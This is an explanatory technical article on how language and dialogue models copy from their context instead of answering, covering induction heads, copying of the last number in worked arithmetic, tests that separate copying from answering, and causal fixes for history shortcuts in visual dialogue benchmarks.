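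Repetition in the training text is a major cause of induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that their formation depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second. When they form depends on the amount of text per training step and the context length, but not on model size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a minimal task in which the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training on text arranged so that induction can't predict the correct next token, which is meant to suppress copying.

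*What Survives the Reset* also supports the idea that models learn to copy early in training. A language model that had already trained on a little natural text had 45% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than a fresh model after both trained on 10 million more words. After 300 million words, the advantage was only 1%. Transplanting one induction circuit into an untrained model gave about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. Much of what a model gains from its first training text therefore seems to be the ability to copy, which a model without that earlier training soon learns anyway.

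### Copying by context and by position

An induction head finds its place by matching the surrounding text. People who copy a long number by hand can instead count the digits they have written. The two methods give the same result unless the text repeats itself. In the string 011010, for example, "01" is followed by 1 the first time and by 0 the second time, so matching only the last two symbols doesn't determine which comes next.

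This ambiguity affects even strong models. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus to reproduce strings of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. In tests run in June 2026, all five failed on a substantial share of inputs, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, so those three models may do better with more reasoning.

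In a further test with three of the models, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until the string had 1,000 letters, then changed some letters at random. The models were less accurate when more of the repetition remained. Repetition would not make the task harder for a model that tracked positions correctly, so this result suggests that the models were matching by context.

The two methods can work equally well on the training data. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy random strings of up to 100 characters, made from two equally common symbols. The models copied new strings of the same kind perfectly but did poorly on strings with more repetition. In a random string, a long enough run of preceding symbols almost always identifies the right place, so both methods fit the training examples. The models seem to have learned to match preceding symbols, which is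 less reliable when a string repeats itself. Training on strings with unequal amounts of the two symbols fixed this, but only up to the lengths seen in training. Attention maps from one of these retrained models showed a mixture of the two methods.

Wen and colleagues blame the way transformers represent position. Standard methods make it easy for a model to look back by a fixed distance, but the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string. They instead gave each token a row and a column, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line have matching columns. After further training on copying, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this change copied 100% of highly repetitive strings at the shortest length tested (1K), while the standard version copied 21.6%. The change makes positions easier to track but doesn't help a model decide whether to copy.

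Dialogue histories contain repeated phrases too, such as "the man just stands by the door" in two answers about the same video. A model that copies by context could start copying from one turn and continue with words from another. Wen and colleagues didn't test conversations, so how often this happens is unknown.

### When a similar example controls the answer

In most prompts, copying and reasoning lead to the same answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in which the two lead to different answers. Each prompt defines endings in an invented language, such as "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". The model sees that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um" and must then translate "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every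 prompt, so a model can't memorise them. The closest example corresponds to an earlier dialogue turn that resembles the current question, and "many" corresponds to the word that makes the new question different.

The researchers compared the probabilities of the correct answer, *p*<sub>r</sub>, and the copied one, *p*<sub>c</sub>:

$$m = \ln p_r - \ln p_c, \qquad P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

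Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of 0.70 or more and eight had a P(copy) of 0.30 or less. Size didn't explain the split, since Pythia-12B scored 0.80 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09.

Yang and colleagues tested which part of the prompt controlled the answer by leaving the text in place but blocking attention to parts of it from the position where the model writes the answer. When they blocked the ending in the closest example, Pythia-2.8B switched from preferring the copied answer to preferring the correct one. Qwen3-8B switched from the correct answer to the copied one when they blocked the requested value ("many").

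| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| P(copy) | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Correct answer ranked first of four | 12% | 100% |
| Correct answer written without candidates | 5% | 93% |
| *m* with the full prompt | −2.1 | +8.9 |
| *m* after blocking the closest ending | +2.6 | |
| *m* after blocking the requested value | | −1.5 |

This is causal evidence, which attention weights alone don't provide. The size of the effect in Pythia is less certain, because low-precision arithmetic exaggerated the changes caused by blocking the closest ending. The exaggeration ranged from 13% to 62% in these models, but the direction of the changes stayed the same when the researchers repeated the calculation at higher precision.

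The Pythia models could use the question to choose among existing forms but could rarely build a new one. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues ran a second prompt that asked for the other value, took the network's internal vector at that word and put it into the original run. When the new target was a combination already in the prompt, the Pythia models wrote it 59% to 69% of the time. They wrote combinations they had never seen at most 8% of the time, compared with 91% for Qwen3-8B. A dialogue model that copies an answer could likewise have registered the question but been unable to work out the answer.

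Silencing the five attention heads that pushed hardest towards the copied answer raised *m* by 0.7 to 2.0 nats in several models, but the preference for copying remained. Another test, on Pythia-2.8B, replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads with outputs from unrelated prompts. This damaged useful copying more than it helped the model find new answers. Accuracy fell from 81% to 56% on combinations shown in the prompt and rose from 5% to 11% on unseen ones.

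In versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training, the closest example had more influence than the requested value until somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on the four-way choice rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens. The model did not regularly write correct unseen forms until about 3.6 trillion tokens, when it did so for 15% of prompts. Several other models followed the same order, but in one older OLMo model, the closest example and the requested value alternated as the stronger influence until after accuracy had risen.

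The examples used in fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, affect how much a model copies. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on prompts that required unseen combinations, its accuracy passed 90% within 50 steps, or 1,600 prompts. In another run, every requested combination already appeared in the prompt on a different word, so copying endings could also succeed. The model first became a stronger copier. After 250 steps, P(copy) on the test prompts was 0.83, and the influence of the closest ending had grown from about 5 nats to about 31. It later learned to apply the definitions, and from step 1,000 it ranked the correct unseen form first in 70% to 78% of cases. This order fits the loss argument well, although it was observed in a single run.

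The study doesn't explain why models such as Pythia and Qwen3 ended up so different. Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2-7B was also still copying at that point in its own training, so a short training run may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE-1B-7B still preferred the copied answer after 5 trillion tokens. Differences in the models' training text are another plausible cause, but nobody has isolated their effect.

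### When the last number becomes the answer

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) found an even simpler form of copying in three small models that solve arithmetic problems by writing out their steps. He placed a worked solution at the start of the model's reply, added the usual marker for a final answer and let the model write the number. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the main tests used only problems the model could already solve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and each row uses a slightly different set of problems.

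| Worked solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and final number correct | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Steps wrong, final number correct | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Steps correct, final number wrong | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Steps correct, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No worked solution | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Wrong steps barely mattered as long as the last number was right. With correct steps and a wrong last number, Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number more than 90% of the time. Both models did better when that number was removed, so they could sometimes finish the calculation themselves but didn't when there was a number to copy. For about three-quarters of the cut-off solutions, one more arithmetic operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence would have given the answer.

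The wording around the number also mattered. Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time after a phrase such as "the answer is", 45% of the time when the number stood alone and 21% of the time after "Note:". The models are therefore more likely to copy a number when it is presented as the answer, which is usually sensible, and don't just copy whatever comes last.

Liu also reports that when the models wrote their own solutions, even their wrong answers matched the last number in the solution 90.5% to 95.7% of the time. He treats this as further evidence of the shortcut, but it is weaker evidence than the replacement tests, because a model that made an arithmetic mistake and then correctly reported its result would also produce a match.

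The three models did not share a common copying circuit. Disabling the five heads that attended most to the answer cut Llama's accuracy from 99% to 79%, and none of its 21 wrong answers was an exact copy. Disabling the top five had no effect on Qwen, whose accuracy fell by about half only after 17 heads were disabled. Larger models were more selective about what they copied. Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong last number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on how the number was chosen.

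The shortcut should matter less where there is no final number to copy. Liu tested this by shuffling the steps of worked solutions. On arithmetic problems, the three models kept 68% to 87% of the benefit of the solution. On logical deduction questions with letter answers, Qwen kept 44% of its original accuracy and Llama kept 21%. On a task that involved tracking objects as people swapped them, Qwen kept 45.5% of its accuracy above chance and Llama kept 6.8%. These percentages use different baselines, and Llama's original accuracy on logical deduction was only 43%, compared with 33% for guessing. Shuffling also destroys information in the tracking task, since the order of the swaps determines who ends up with each object. The copying explanation predicts the drop, but a model that followed the steps properly would also lose accuracy.

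The experiments show that the last number controls the answer in these small models, but not how the models came to rely on it. They relied on it before instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Worked solutions in training text usually end with their result, so copying the last number would nearly always have been correct there. The habit may also come from examples that fit both copying and reasoning, but Liu didn't test this by changing the training data.

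## Tests that tell copying from answering

Liu changed the last number of a worked solution and checked whether the answer changed with it, which showed that small models copy that number. Most evidence about dialogue models is less direct. It comes from five tests, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: counting the words an answer shares with the input, removing an input, changing the question, changing the history, and blocking the model's attention to part of the text. Blocking attention is stronger evidence than counting words because it interrupts the route the words would take through the network, rather than only comparing wording.

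### A worked example

Suppose a video shows a woman who puts a laptop on a kitchen counter, takes milk from the fridge and drinks it. The caption is "A woman walks into a kitchen and puts a laptop on the counter". In the only earlier turn, the questioner wrote "The woman in the video is my sister Ana, is she alone?" and got the answer "Yes, she is alone".

If the next question is "Who is the woman in the video?", the model answers "The woman in the video is your sister Ana". This copying is useful because only the conversation contains her name. If the next question is "What does she do last?", the model answers "She sets her computer down", which paraphrases the caption and is wrong. The table gives invented results for both answers.

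| Test | "The woman in the video is your sister Ana" | "She sets her computer down" |
|---|---|---|
| Count two-word runs that also occur in the input | 6 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove the video | Same answer | Same answer |
| Change the question | "Who else is in the kitchen?" gets "Nobody else is there" | "What does she take from the fridge?" gets "She sets her computer down" |
| Change the history | With "Maria" for "Ana", the answer names Maria | With "toaster" for "laptop", the answer is "She sets the toaster down" |
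| Block attention to a span | Without "Ana", the model can't name her | Without "puts a laptop on the counter", the answer is "She drinks some milk" |

Word counting gives the wrong result in both cases. Removing the video, changing the history and blocking attention give the same kind of result for the good answer as for the bad one, because the content of both answers came from the text. These three tests can show where an answer came from, but someone still has to judge whether that source answers the question.

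### Counting shared words

The overlap rate is the share of word sequences of a fixed length in a model's output that also occur in its input. Calculating it requires only the input and output text, so researchers can apply it to any model's output, including the long written reasoning of text assistants. A high rate shows that the wording matches, but not where the model got the words, and a model that paraphrases its input can have a rate of zero.

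Ordinary phrases such as "in the video" also inflate the rate. One way to correct for this is to subtract the overlap between the same answers and the histories of unrelated dialogues.

*Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (Kim, Tan and Bansal, 2020) gives an example where shared words suggest copying. An earlier answer in a dialogue about an image mentioned "other 3 persons". For the question "Do they have spectators?", the model chose "No, only 3 persons playing and 1 watching". The phrase "3 persons" refers to different people in the two answers, and the model attended to the earlier turn. Kim and colleagues say only that the model "might" have memorised the phrase. They are right to be cautious, because attention weights alone can't show why the model ranked that answer first.

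### Removing an input

In a partial-input test, researchers train or run a model without the image, the history or the question and compare its score with the full model's. If the score barely falls, the benchmark doesn't require that input.

Two groups first checked how many VisDial questions people could answer without the history. Kim and colleagues had two annotators judge 1,000 questions about 100 images, with the reference answers in view. Both annotators thought the image was enough for 81% of the questions. The researchers counted the other 19%, including every disagreement, as needing the history. In a separate check of 200 questions, only two were answerable from the history alone. In *History for Visual Dialog* (2020), Agarwal, Bui and colleagues showed three online workers an image and a question without the earlier turns. Of the 885 questions on which at least two workers agreed,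 67% could be answered from the image and 11% needed the history. Most of the rest called for common sense or a guess. The 11% is lower than Kim and colleagues' 19%, which makes sense because Kim and colleagues had no such middle categories.

Both figures are well below the 38% of VisDial questions that contain a pronoun or similar reference. The image often makes the reference clear, as when a question mentions "he" and the picture shows only one boy.

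The two groups then compared models on two ranking scores. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank of the recorded answer, so second place earns 0.5. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives credit for every candidate that people judged relevant:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} r^*_i / \log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the relevance, from 0 to 1, of the candidate that the model ranked in place *i*, *r*\*<sub>i</sub> are the same relevances sorted from highest to lowest, and *K* is the number of candidates with relevance above 0. The table gives both scores as percentages. Every model also received the question.

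| Study | Input | NDCG | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Image | 61.04 | 61.25 |
| | Image, caption, 1 earlier turn | 59.29 | 62.86 |
| | Image, caption, 5 earlier turns | 58.24 | 64.29 |
| | Image, full history | 57.81 | 64.47 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | History | 51.67 | 59.65 |
| | Image | 59.94 | 59.67 |
| | Image, history | 60.27 | 64.33 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 97 questions that need history | Image | 52.07 | 55.55 |
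| | Image, history | 53.01 | 61.24 |

A model without the image scored as well on MRR as a model without the history, although people could answer almost nothing from the history alone. Kim and colleagues found that giving their models more history raised MRR and lowered NDCG. They conclude that models with the history pick up keywords and patterns that help them find the exact recorded answer, while the image-only model generalises better.

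Agarwal and colleagues' results also suggest that the history does more than supply missing information. Adding it raised MRR by 5.7 points on the 97 questions that need it and by 4.7 points on the whole validation set. A 5.7-point gain on only the 11% of questions that need history would have raised the overall score by about 0.6 points, and the same gain on every question outside the 67% that people can answer from the image would have raised it by less than 2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from that 67%.

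Keyword copying could explain this, but so could the answerer's personal habits, such as writing "nope" instead of "no", which also show up in earlier turns. NDCG mostly ignores such differences, which may be why the history improves it so little. But NDCG has a weakness too, because a model can score well on it while giving noncommittal answers. After Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the relevance judgements, its NDCG rose to 72.22 while its MRR fell to 42.38. At least 13% of its top answers on the 97 questions were replies such as "I can't tell".

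Text-only models did even better on AVSD, the video task. According to *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), language models without video or sound had performed strongly in the previous competition. *Entropy-Enhanced Multimodal Attention Model for Scene-Aware Dialogue Generation* (2019) reports a CIDEr score of 0.765 for a model given only the dialogue, summary and caption, compared with 0.766 for a baseline that also used the video. The paper's full system did better, so it still argues that videos contain important information missing from the text.

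Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Text and Video*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Their system won the next competition. People rated its answers on a five-level scale for qualities such as correctness and naturalness.

| Input | CIDEr, seventh challenge | CIDEr, eighth challenge | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.261 | 1.231 | 3.934 |
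| Text and video | 1.282 | 1.226 | 3.895 |
| Video and earlier turns, no caption or summary | 1.052 | 1.022 | |

The text-only version got a slightly higher rating than the version with video, and the human reference answers got only 4.000. An extra training task on the video features raised CIDEr to 1.308 and 1.240, a small gain compared with the loss from removing the caption and summary. One earlier turn gave nearly all the benefit of the dialogue. With video and the extra task, CIDEr on the seventh challenge was 1.182 with no earlier turns, 1.305 with one and 1.294 with nine.

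The text contained unusually good hints, so these scores are weaker evidence that the models ignored the video than they appear. The questioner wrote the summary after hearing all ten answers. In an example from Li and colleagues, the summary describes a woman "standing on a stool and fixing something in the hallway". The tenth question asks what the person is doing, and the reference answer begins "she is standing on a stool", so a model can answer correctly from the summary. The scores show that AVSD often doesn't require the video, but not that a model copies text that doesn't answer the question.

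Some partial-input tests train a separate model without the video. Its score measures how well a model can answer from the text alone, not how the full model uses both inputs. Removing the video from an already trained model tests the full model itself, but its errors may then come from receiving an input unlike anything in its training.

### Changing the question

A more direct test keeps the video and the history and asks something else. If *f*(*v*, *h*, *q*) is the model's answer to question *q* about video *v* with history *h*, then replacing *q* with a question *q*′ that has a different correct answer should change the output:

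$$f(v, h, q) \neq f(v, h, q')$$

A tester can change the question and check whether the answer changes too. If the answer stays the same, the question did not control it. The input is still complete and looks natural, so the result is easier to interpret than one from a missing input. In Yoon's clothing example, the tester could replace "what are they both wearing?" with "what are they both holding?". If the model still answered "they both have black hair", it would not be responding to the verb.

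The two questions must really have different answers, which is not always the case for two AVSD questions about the same video.

A changed answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a shortcut can use part of the question. A model might copy the nearest name after "who" and the nearest object after "what". Its answers would then vary with the question without the model interpreting the question as a whole. Changing a single word in the middle of the question is more likely to expose this shortcut than replacing the whole question.

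### Changing the history

The next test keeps the video and the question and edits the earlier text. If the edit doesn't affect the correct answer, the model's answer should stay the same. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, call this property invariance. They write Π(*x*) for the part of an input *x* that determines the correct output. A model *p* is invariant if, for every training input *x* and any other input *x*′,

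$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; p(x) = p(x')$$

If an invariant model answers a training input correctly, it will still answer correctly when the surrounding text changes and the relevant part stays the same. For a question about the woman's last action, the relevant part is the question and the video, so changing the laptop in the caption to a toaster should not affect the answer. If a toaster appears in the answer, it came from the caption, even if the model reworded the sentence so much that the overlap rate is zero.

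For image dialogue, researchers compare a model's accuracy when the earlier answers in the dialogue history are correct (a factual history) with its accuracy when they are false (a wrong history).

Alamri and colleagues tried a milder change, shuffling the earlier question-answer pairs in AVSD. With video and sound, the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 4.39 to 4.76, and they conclude that the order of the turns matters. But the average rank was 7.00 without any history, so shuffling removed only about 14% of the benefit of including it. A model that mostly matched words would show this pattern, but so would one that resolved references correctly, if the order of the turns rarely affected those references.

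The main difficulty is deciding what the edit leaves unchanged. When the history contains the only evidence, as with Ana's name, the answer should change to match the edit. An edit can also accidentally make the question unanswerable. If a tester deletes the turn that introduces "she", the model may fail because the remaining text doesn't identify whom the question is about. Replacing one fact with another of the same kind avoids most of these accidents.

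### Blocking attention to a span

Blocking keeps every word in the input but stops the model from attending to some of them. The tester sets the attention scores for the chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and spreads the weight over the remaining tokens. If the answer then changes, information was reaching it directly from the blocked tokens. Blocking reversed whether Pythia and Qwen3 favored copying an example or applying a definition.

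If blocking the answer's attention to the caption doesn't change the answer, the result is harder to interpret. In a transformer with several layers, later tokens collect information from earlier ones, so the vector for "she" in the question may already contain information about the laptop by the time the model answers. The model could then use that information without attending to the caption directly. A tester can block the caption from every later token, but this also removes information that the model needs to understand the question.

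A change can also mislead, because blocking creates internal conditions that never occurred in training. Blocking an equally long span that should be irrelevant gives a useful comparison. The test also requires access to the network's internals, so outsiders can't run it on a model they can reach only through a company's service.

### Planting a known shortcut

In ordinary dialogue data, nobody knows in advance which shortcut a model has learned, so Yang, Li and colleagues planted one. They trained small transformers, with six layers and about 10.65 million parameters, to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step, keeping only the last digit of each result. They included a signal in the written steps that always agreed with the answer during training, then broke this link in the test problems.

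In one version, the problem squares an intermediate result *z* twice and adds a number *y*. In the training problems, the researchers chose *y* so that the answer equaled *z*. If *z* is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, so *y* is 2 and the answer is 3. A model can get this answer by calculating it or by copying *z*. In a test problem, *y* might be 7 instead, which makes the correct answer 8. A model that copies *z* will still answer 3.

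The researchers compared a model that could read all earlier steps with one that could read only its current subproblem. The percentages in the table are based on 300 problems of each kind for each planted signal.

| Planted signal | Full steps, link intact: correct | Full steps, link broken: correct | Full steps, link broken: planted answer | Subproblem only, link broken: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
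| Intermediate result to copy | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Hidden number in a side calculation | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Sum of the positions of zeros | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

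Accuracy on familiar problems did not reveal the failure. Measuring how often the model gives the planted answer is especially useful because a fall in accuracy alone could mean that the new problems were harder. A model that gives the planted value 92.7% of the time is clearly relying on it. The same measure would improve tests on dialogue. After changing "laptop" to "toaster", a tester should record how often the model mentions a toaster as well as how often it is wrong.

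These conditions strongly favour a shortcut because the signal matched the answer in every training example, whereas repeated words in real dialogues are right only some of the time. Hiding the earlier steps worked because the researchers knew exactly which text each subproblem needed. They also left out versions in which the visible text revealed the planted value, because the restricted model could then learn the shortcut too. A dialogue model can't simply ignore the history, because it needs the history to name Ana.

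### Finding shortcut examples by their gradients

Another approach looks for the training examples that teach a shortcut. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, use each example's gradient, the list of numbers that tells training how to adjust every parameter. They measure two things:

$$A(s) = \cos(g_s, g_V), \qquad R(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}{\sum_{t \in \text{answer or reasoning}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}$$

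*A* compares the gradient of example *s* with the average gradient on a separate validation set where the shortcut doesn't work. A low value means that learning from the example does little for problems that require the true rule. *R* is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the tokens of the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. With the settings in the paper, the shortcut score and the example's weight in training are

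$$S = \max(0,\, 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\, R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

An example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.8 scores 0.7 and keeps about 12% of its normal weight. The method also removes parts of suspicious examples' gradients.

Cao and colleagues tested it on three artificial tasks with a model of about 3.2 million parameters. In the arithmetic task, the true rule was whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was whether the first number is at least 5. The shortcut rule governed 70% of the training examples. With ordinary training, average accuracy across the tasks was 68.8% overall and 19.4% on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. With the new method, those figures were 92.5% and 87.9%.

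The evidence that it identifies shortcut examples is much weaker. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were shortcut examples with the share of shortcut examples it flagged, was 0.64. A simpler method that removes examples the model is already confident about scored 0.69. If the shortcut examples are the 70% that follow the shortcut rule, flagging every example would score 0.82.

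The tasks also differ from dialogue in their labels. A training example with the numbers 6 and 1 that follows the shortcut rule has the wrong label, because the sum is only 7. In dialogue data, the answers that encourage copying are mostly correct, so their gradients may be harder to distinguish. Someone would also have to collect validation questions on which copying fails before the method could be used.

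### When a fix leaves other shortcuts in place

A model can pass a test for one shortcut and still rely on another. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) showed this for single questions about images. The usual test at the time, VQA-CP v2, changed which answers were common for each type of question, such as "what color", so it could expose a model that guessed from the question type, but not one that answered "green" whenever the question contained the word "grass".

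Si and colleagues built nine test sets, each for a different cue or combination of cues. The cues were the question type, keywords in the question and objects in the image. For the keyword set, they labelled each question with the word most strongly associated with its answer, grouped questions with the same word, and kept those whose answers were rare in their group. A model that relies on the usual answer for that word will get these questions wrong.

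They then tested LMH, a training method designed to stop models from guessing by question type, on a model called UpDn.

| Test | UpDn | UpDn with LMH |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.57 | 52.01 |
| Question type | 32.43 | 33.36 |
| Keyword | 45.10 | 43.97 |
| Average of the nine sets | 46.80 | 45.85 |
| Ordinary test questions | 65.20 | 56.89 |

LMH gained more than 10 points on VQA-CP v2 but improved on only three of the nine new sets, each by less than a point. Even its gain on question type nearly disappeared. Si and colleagues blame the design of VQA-CP v2, where the common answers in training are almost the reverse of those in the test, so a method can do well by avoiding answers that were common in training. Researchers had also used the VQA-CP v2 test questions to choose between versions of their models.

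The nine sets share some questions, so they don't isolate nine separate habits, but they still show why a dialogue model needs more than one test after a fix. Training that stops it from copying earlier turns could leave it restating the question or giving the most common answer. LXMERT, which had much more prior training on images and text, did better than UpDn on all nine sets, but it too had a gap of more than 18 points, averaging 53.70 on the nine sets and scoring 72.21 on ordinary questions.

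## Removing the direct influence of history on the answer

One way to reduce copying from the dialogue history is to keep the history away from the part of the network that chooses the answer. Qi and colleagues, who won the 2019 Visual Dialog Challenge on VisDial, made this one of their two causal principles. Removing this direct link reduced copying slightly, but most of their improvement came from training on human judgements of relevance. Other researchers keep the history and subtract what a model would predict from text alone, or train the model to respond to the parts of its input that matter.

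### A causal graph of image dialogue

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from one thing to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The table lists the arrows that Qi and colleagues drew for the models of the time. "Visual knowledge" is their term for the information in the image that is relevant to the question.

| Arrow | Example |
|---|---|
| History → question | An earlier turn mentions a man, so the questioner writes "is he wearing glasses?" |
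| Question → visual knowledge | The question makes the man's face relevant |
| Image → visual knowledge | The photograph shows whether there are glasses |
| Question → answer | The question calls for "yes" or "no" |
| Visual knowledge → answer | The glasses make the answer "yes" |
| History → answer | The model receives the earlier turns when it scores the answers |

Qi and colleagues propose deleting the last arrow. In their view, the history's job is to explain words such as "he" in the question, and the answer should then depend only on the question and the image. They compare this to double-blind review of research papers. A well-known researcher may well write better papers, but reviewers should judge the paper without knowing the name. If the history has no other route to the answer, it adds no information once the question *Q* and the visual knowledge *V* are known:

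$$P(A \mid Q, V, H) = P(A \mid Q, V)$$

A model that receives the history directly can learn other connections. In all the models Qi and colleagues tested, for example, the top-ranked answers tended to be about as long as the average answer in the history.

The graph oversimplifies how people answer. The answerers could also see the earlier turns, and they had habits, such as writing full sentences, that lasted through a conversation. Qi and colleagues address this with their other principle, which adds an unobserved "user preference" to the graph.

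### What cutting the link changed

Qi and colleagues cut the link in four models by removing the history from the final vector that each model compares with the candidate answers. In the table, "preference" means their adjustment for user preference. Both scores are percentages on the VisDial validation set.

| Model | Score | Original | Link cut | Preference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF | NDCG | 57.21 | 61.88 | 72.65 | 73.63 |
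| | MRR | 64.33 | 61.46 | 50.18 | 50.56 |
| HCIAE | NDCG | 56.98 | 60.12 | 71.50 | 71.99 |
| | MRR | 64.13 | 61.00 | 46.96 | 46.83 |
| CoAtt | NDCG | 56.46 | 60.27 | 71.41 | 71.87 |
| | MRR | 63.81 | 60.97 | 47.32 | 46.41 |
| RvA | NDCG | 56.74 | 61.02 | 71.44 | 72.88 |
| | MRR | 64.49 | 62.00 | 50.33 | 49.34 |

Removing only the direct link from history to the answer raised NDCG by 3.1 to 4.7 points and lowered MRR by 2.5 to 3.1 points. Kim and colleagues found almost the same trade-off when they compared their image-only model with their model that used the full history.

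Whether removing the history's direct influence improves a model depends on the metric. MRR uses only the rank of the recorded answer, while NDCG gives credit for every candidate that people judged relevant. Qi and colleagues argue that MRR rewards the shortcut because the recorded answers in a dialogue all come from one person. If that person likes long answers, a model that sees the history can learn to rank "Yes, I can see a dog" above the equally correct "Yes".

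In a constructed example, the question is "is he wearing glasses?" and the recorded answer is "yes he is". People gave "yes he is" and "yes" a relevance of 1, "i think so" 0.5, and every other candidate answer 0.

| Rank | Model that follows the answerer's style | Model without the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes he is | yes |
| 2 | yes he has a hat | i think so |
| 3 | yes | yes he is |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.33 |
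| NDCG | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The model without the history has three acceptable answers at the top and still gets a third of the other model's reciprocal rank.

Das and colleagues found that the history also helps people on scores of this kind. Participants who had the history but couldn't see the image placed the recorded answer among their top five choices 70.53% of the time. The best model, which also had the image, did so 69.39% of the time. Almost no VisDial question can be answered from the history alone, so participants must often have inferred the answer from what was plausible and how the answerer tended to write.

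The argument explains why MRR could fall without any loss of understanding, but MRR would also fall if the model could no longer tell whom "he" refers to. Two measures of copying give more direct evidence. Qi and colleagues counted how often object words from the history, such as "sink" and "counter", appeared in the ten highest-ranked candidates. Cutting the link reduced the count from about 5,200 to about 4,800. They describe this as a decrease of about 10%, although the rounded figures give 8%. On questions where the history contained a "yes" but the right answer was "no", cutting the link made "yes" fall from an average rank of 4.82 to 6.63.

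Both changes are in the right direction but small. More than 90% of the word matches remained, and the wrong "yes" was still near the top of a list of 100. Some of the remaining matches are probably legitimate, because a good answer about a kitchen may mention a sink that came up earlier. Qi and colleagues don't report how many matches occur in the answers that people judged relevant, which would show how many to expect from a model that doesn't copy. They also don't report the rank of "yes" in dialogues without an earlier "yes", so part of its drop in rank could come from a general change in how the models rank short answers.

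### The larger gain came from relevance scores

The preference adjustment, which has little to do with copying, produced a much larger gain. Qi and colleagues treat user preference as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, people who have been talking about "he" may prefer both to ask about him and to answer "Yes, he is" instead of "Yes".

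Suppose half of all dialogues are chatty and half are terse. Answers are full sentences 80% of the time in chatty dialogues and 20% of the time in terse ones, regardless of the question's wording. If 90% of the questions that begin "can you tell me" come from chatty dialogues, such a question gets a full sentence 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A model trained on these dialogues would learn that the wording calls for a full sentence. Weighting the two kinds of dialogue by how common they are overall gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, which is the correct rate when the wording is assigned at random.

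The general formula for image dialogue is

$$P(A \mid do(Q,H,I)) = \sum_u P(A \mid Q,H,I,u)\,P(u \mid H)$$

where *I* is the image and *u* is a possible preference. The *do* means that someone sets the inputs by intervention, instead of observing inputs that the preference helped to produce.

Nobody recorded the preferences, so Qi and colleagues approximated them. One version uses how often each answer occurs with each of 55 question types. The others use relevance scores that people gave to candidate answers for a small part of the training data. The best version learns a "hidden dictionary" of 100 vectors, starting from the 100 most popular answers. The table shows results for LF, and its MRR column is for the version that keeps the link.

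| Preference adjustment for LF | Trains on relevance scores | NDCG | NDCG, link cut | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57.21 | 61.88 | 64.33 |
| Answers common for the question type | No | 58.97 | 62.87 | 64.42 |
| Plain regression on the scores | Yes | 67.82 | 69.47 | 51.82 |
| Ranking loss | Yes | 72.36 | 73.42 | 50.38 |
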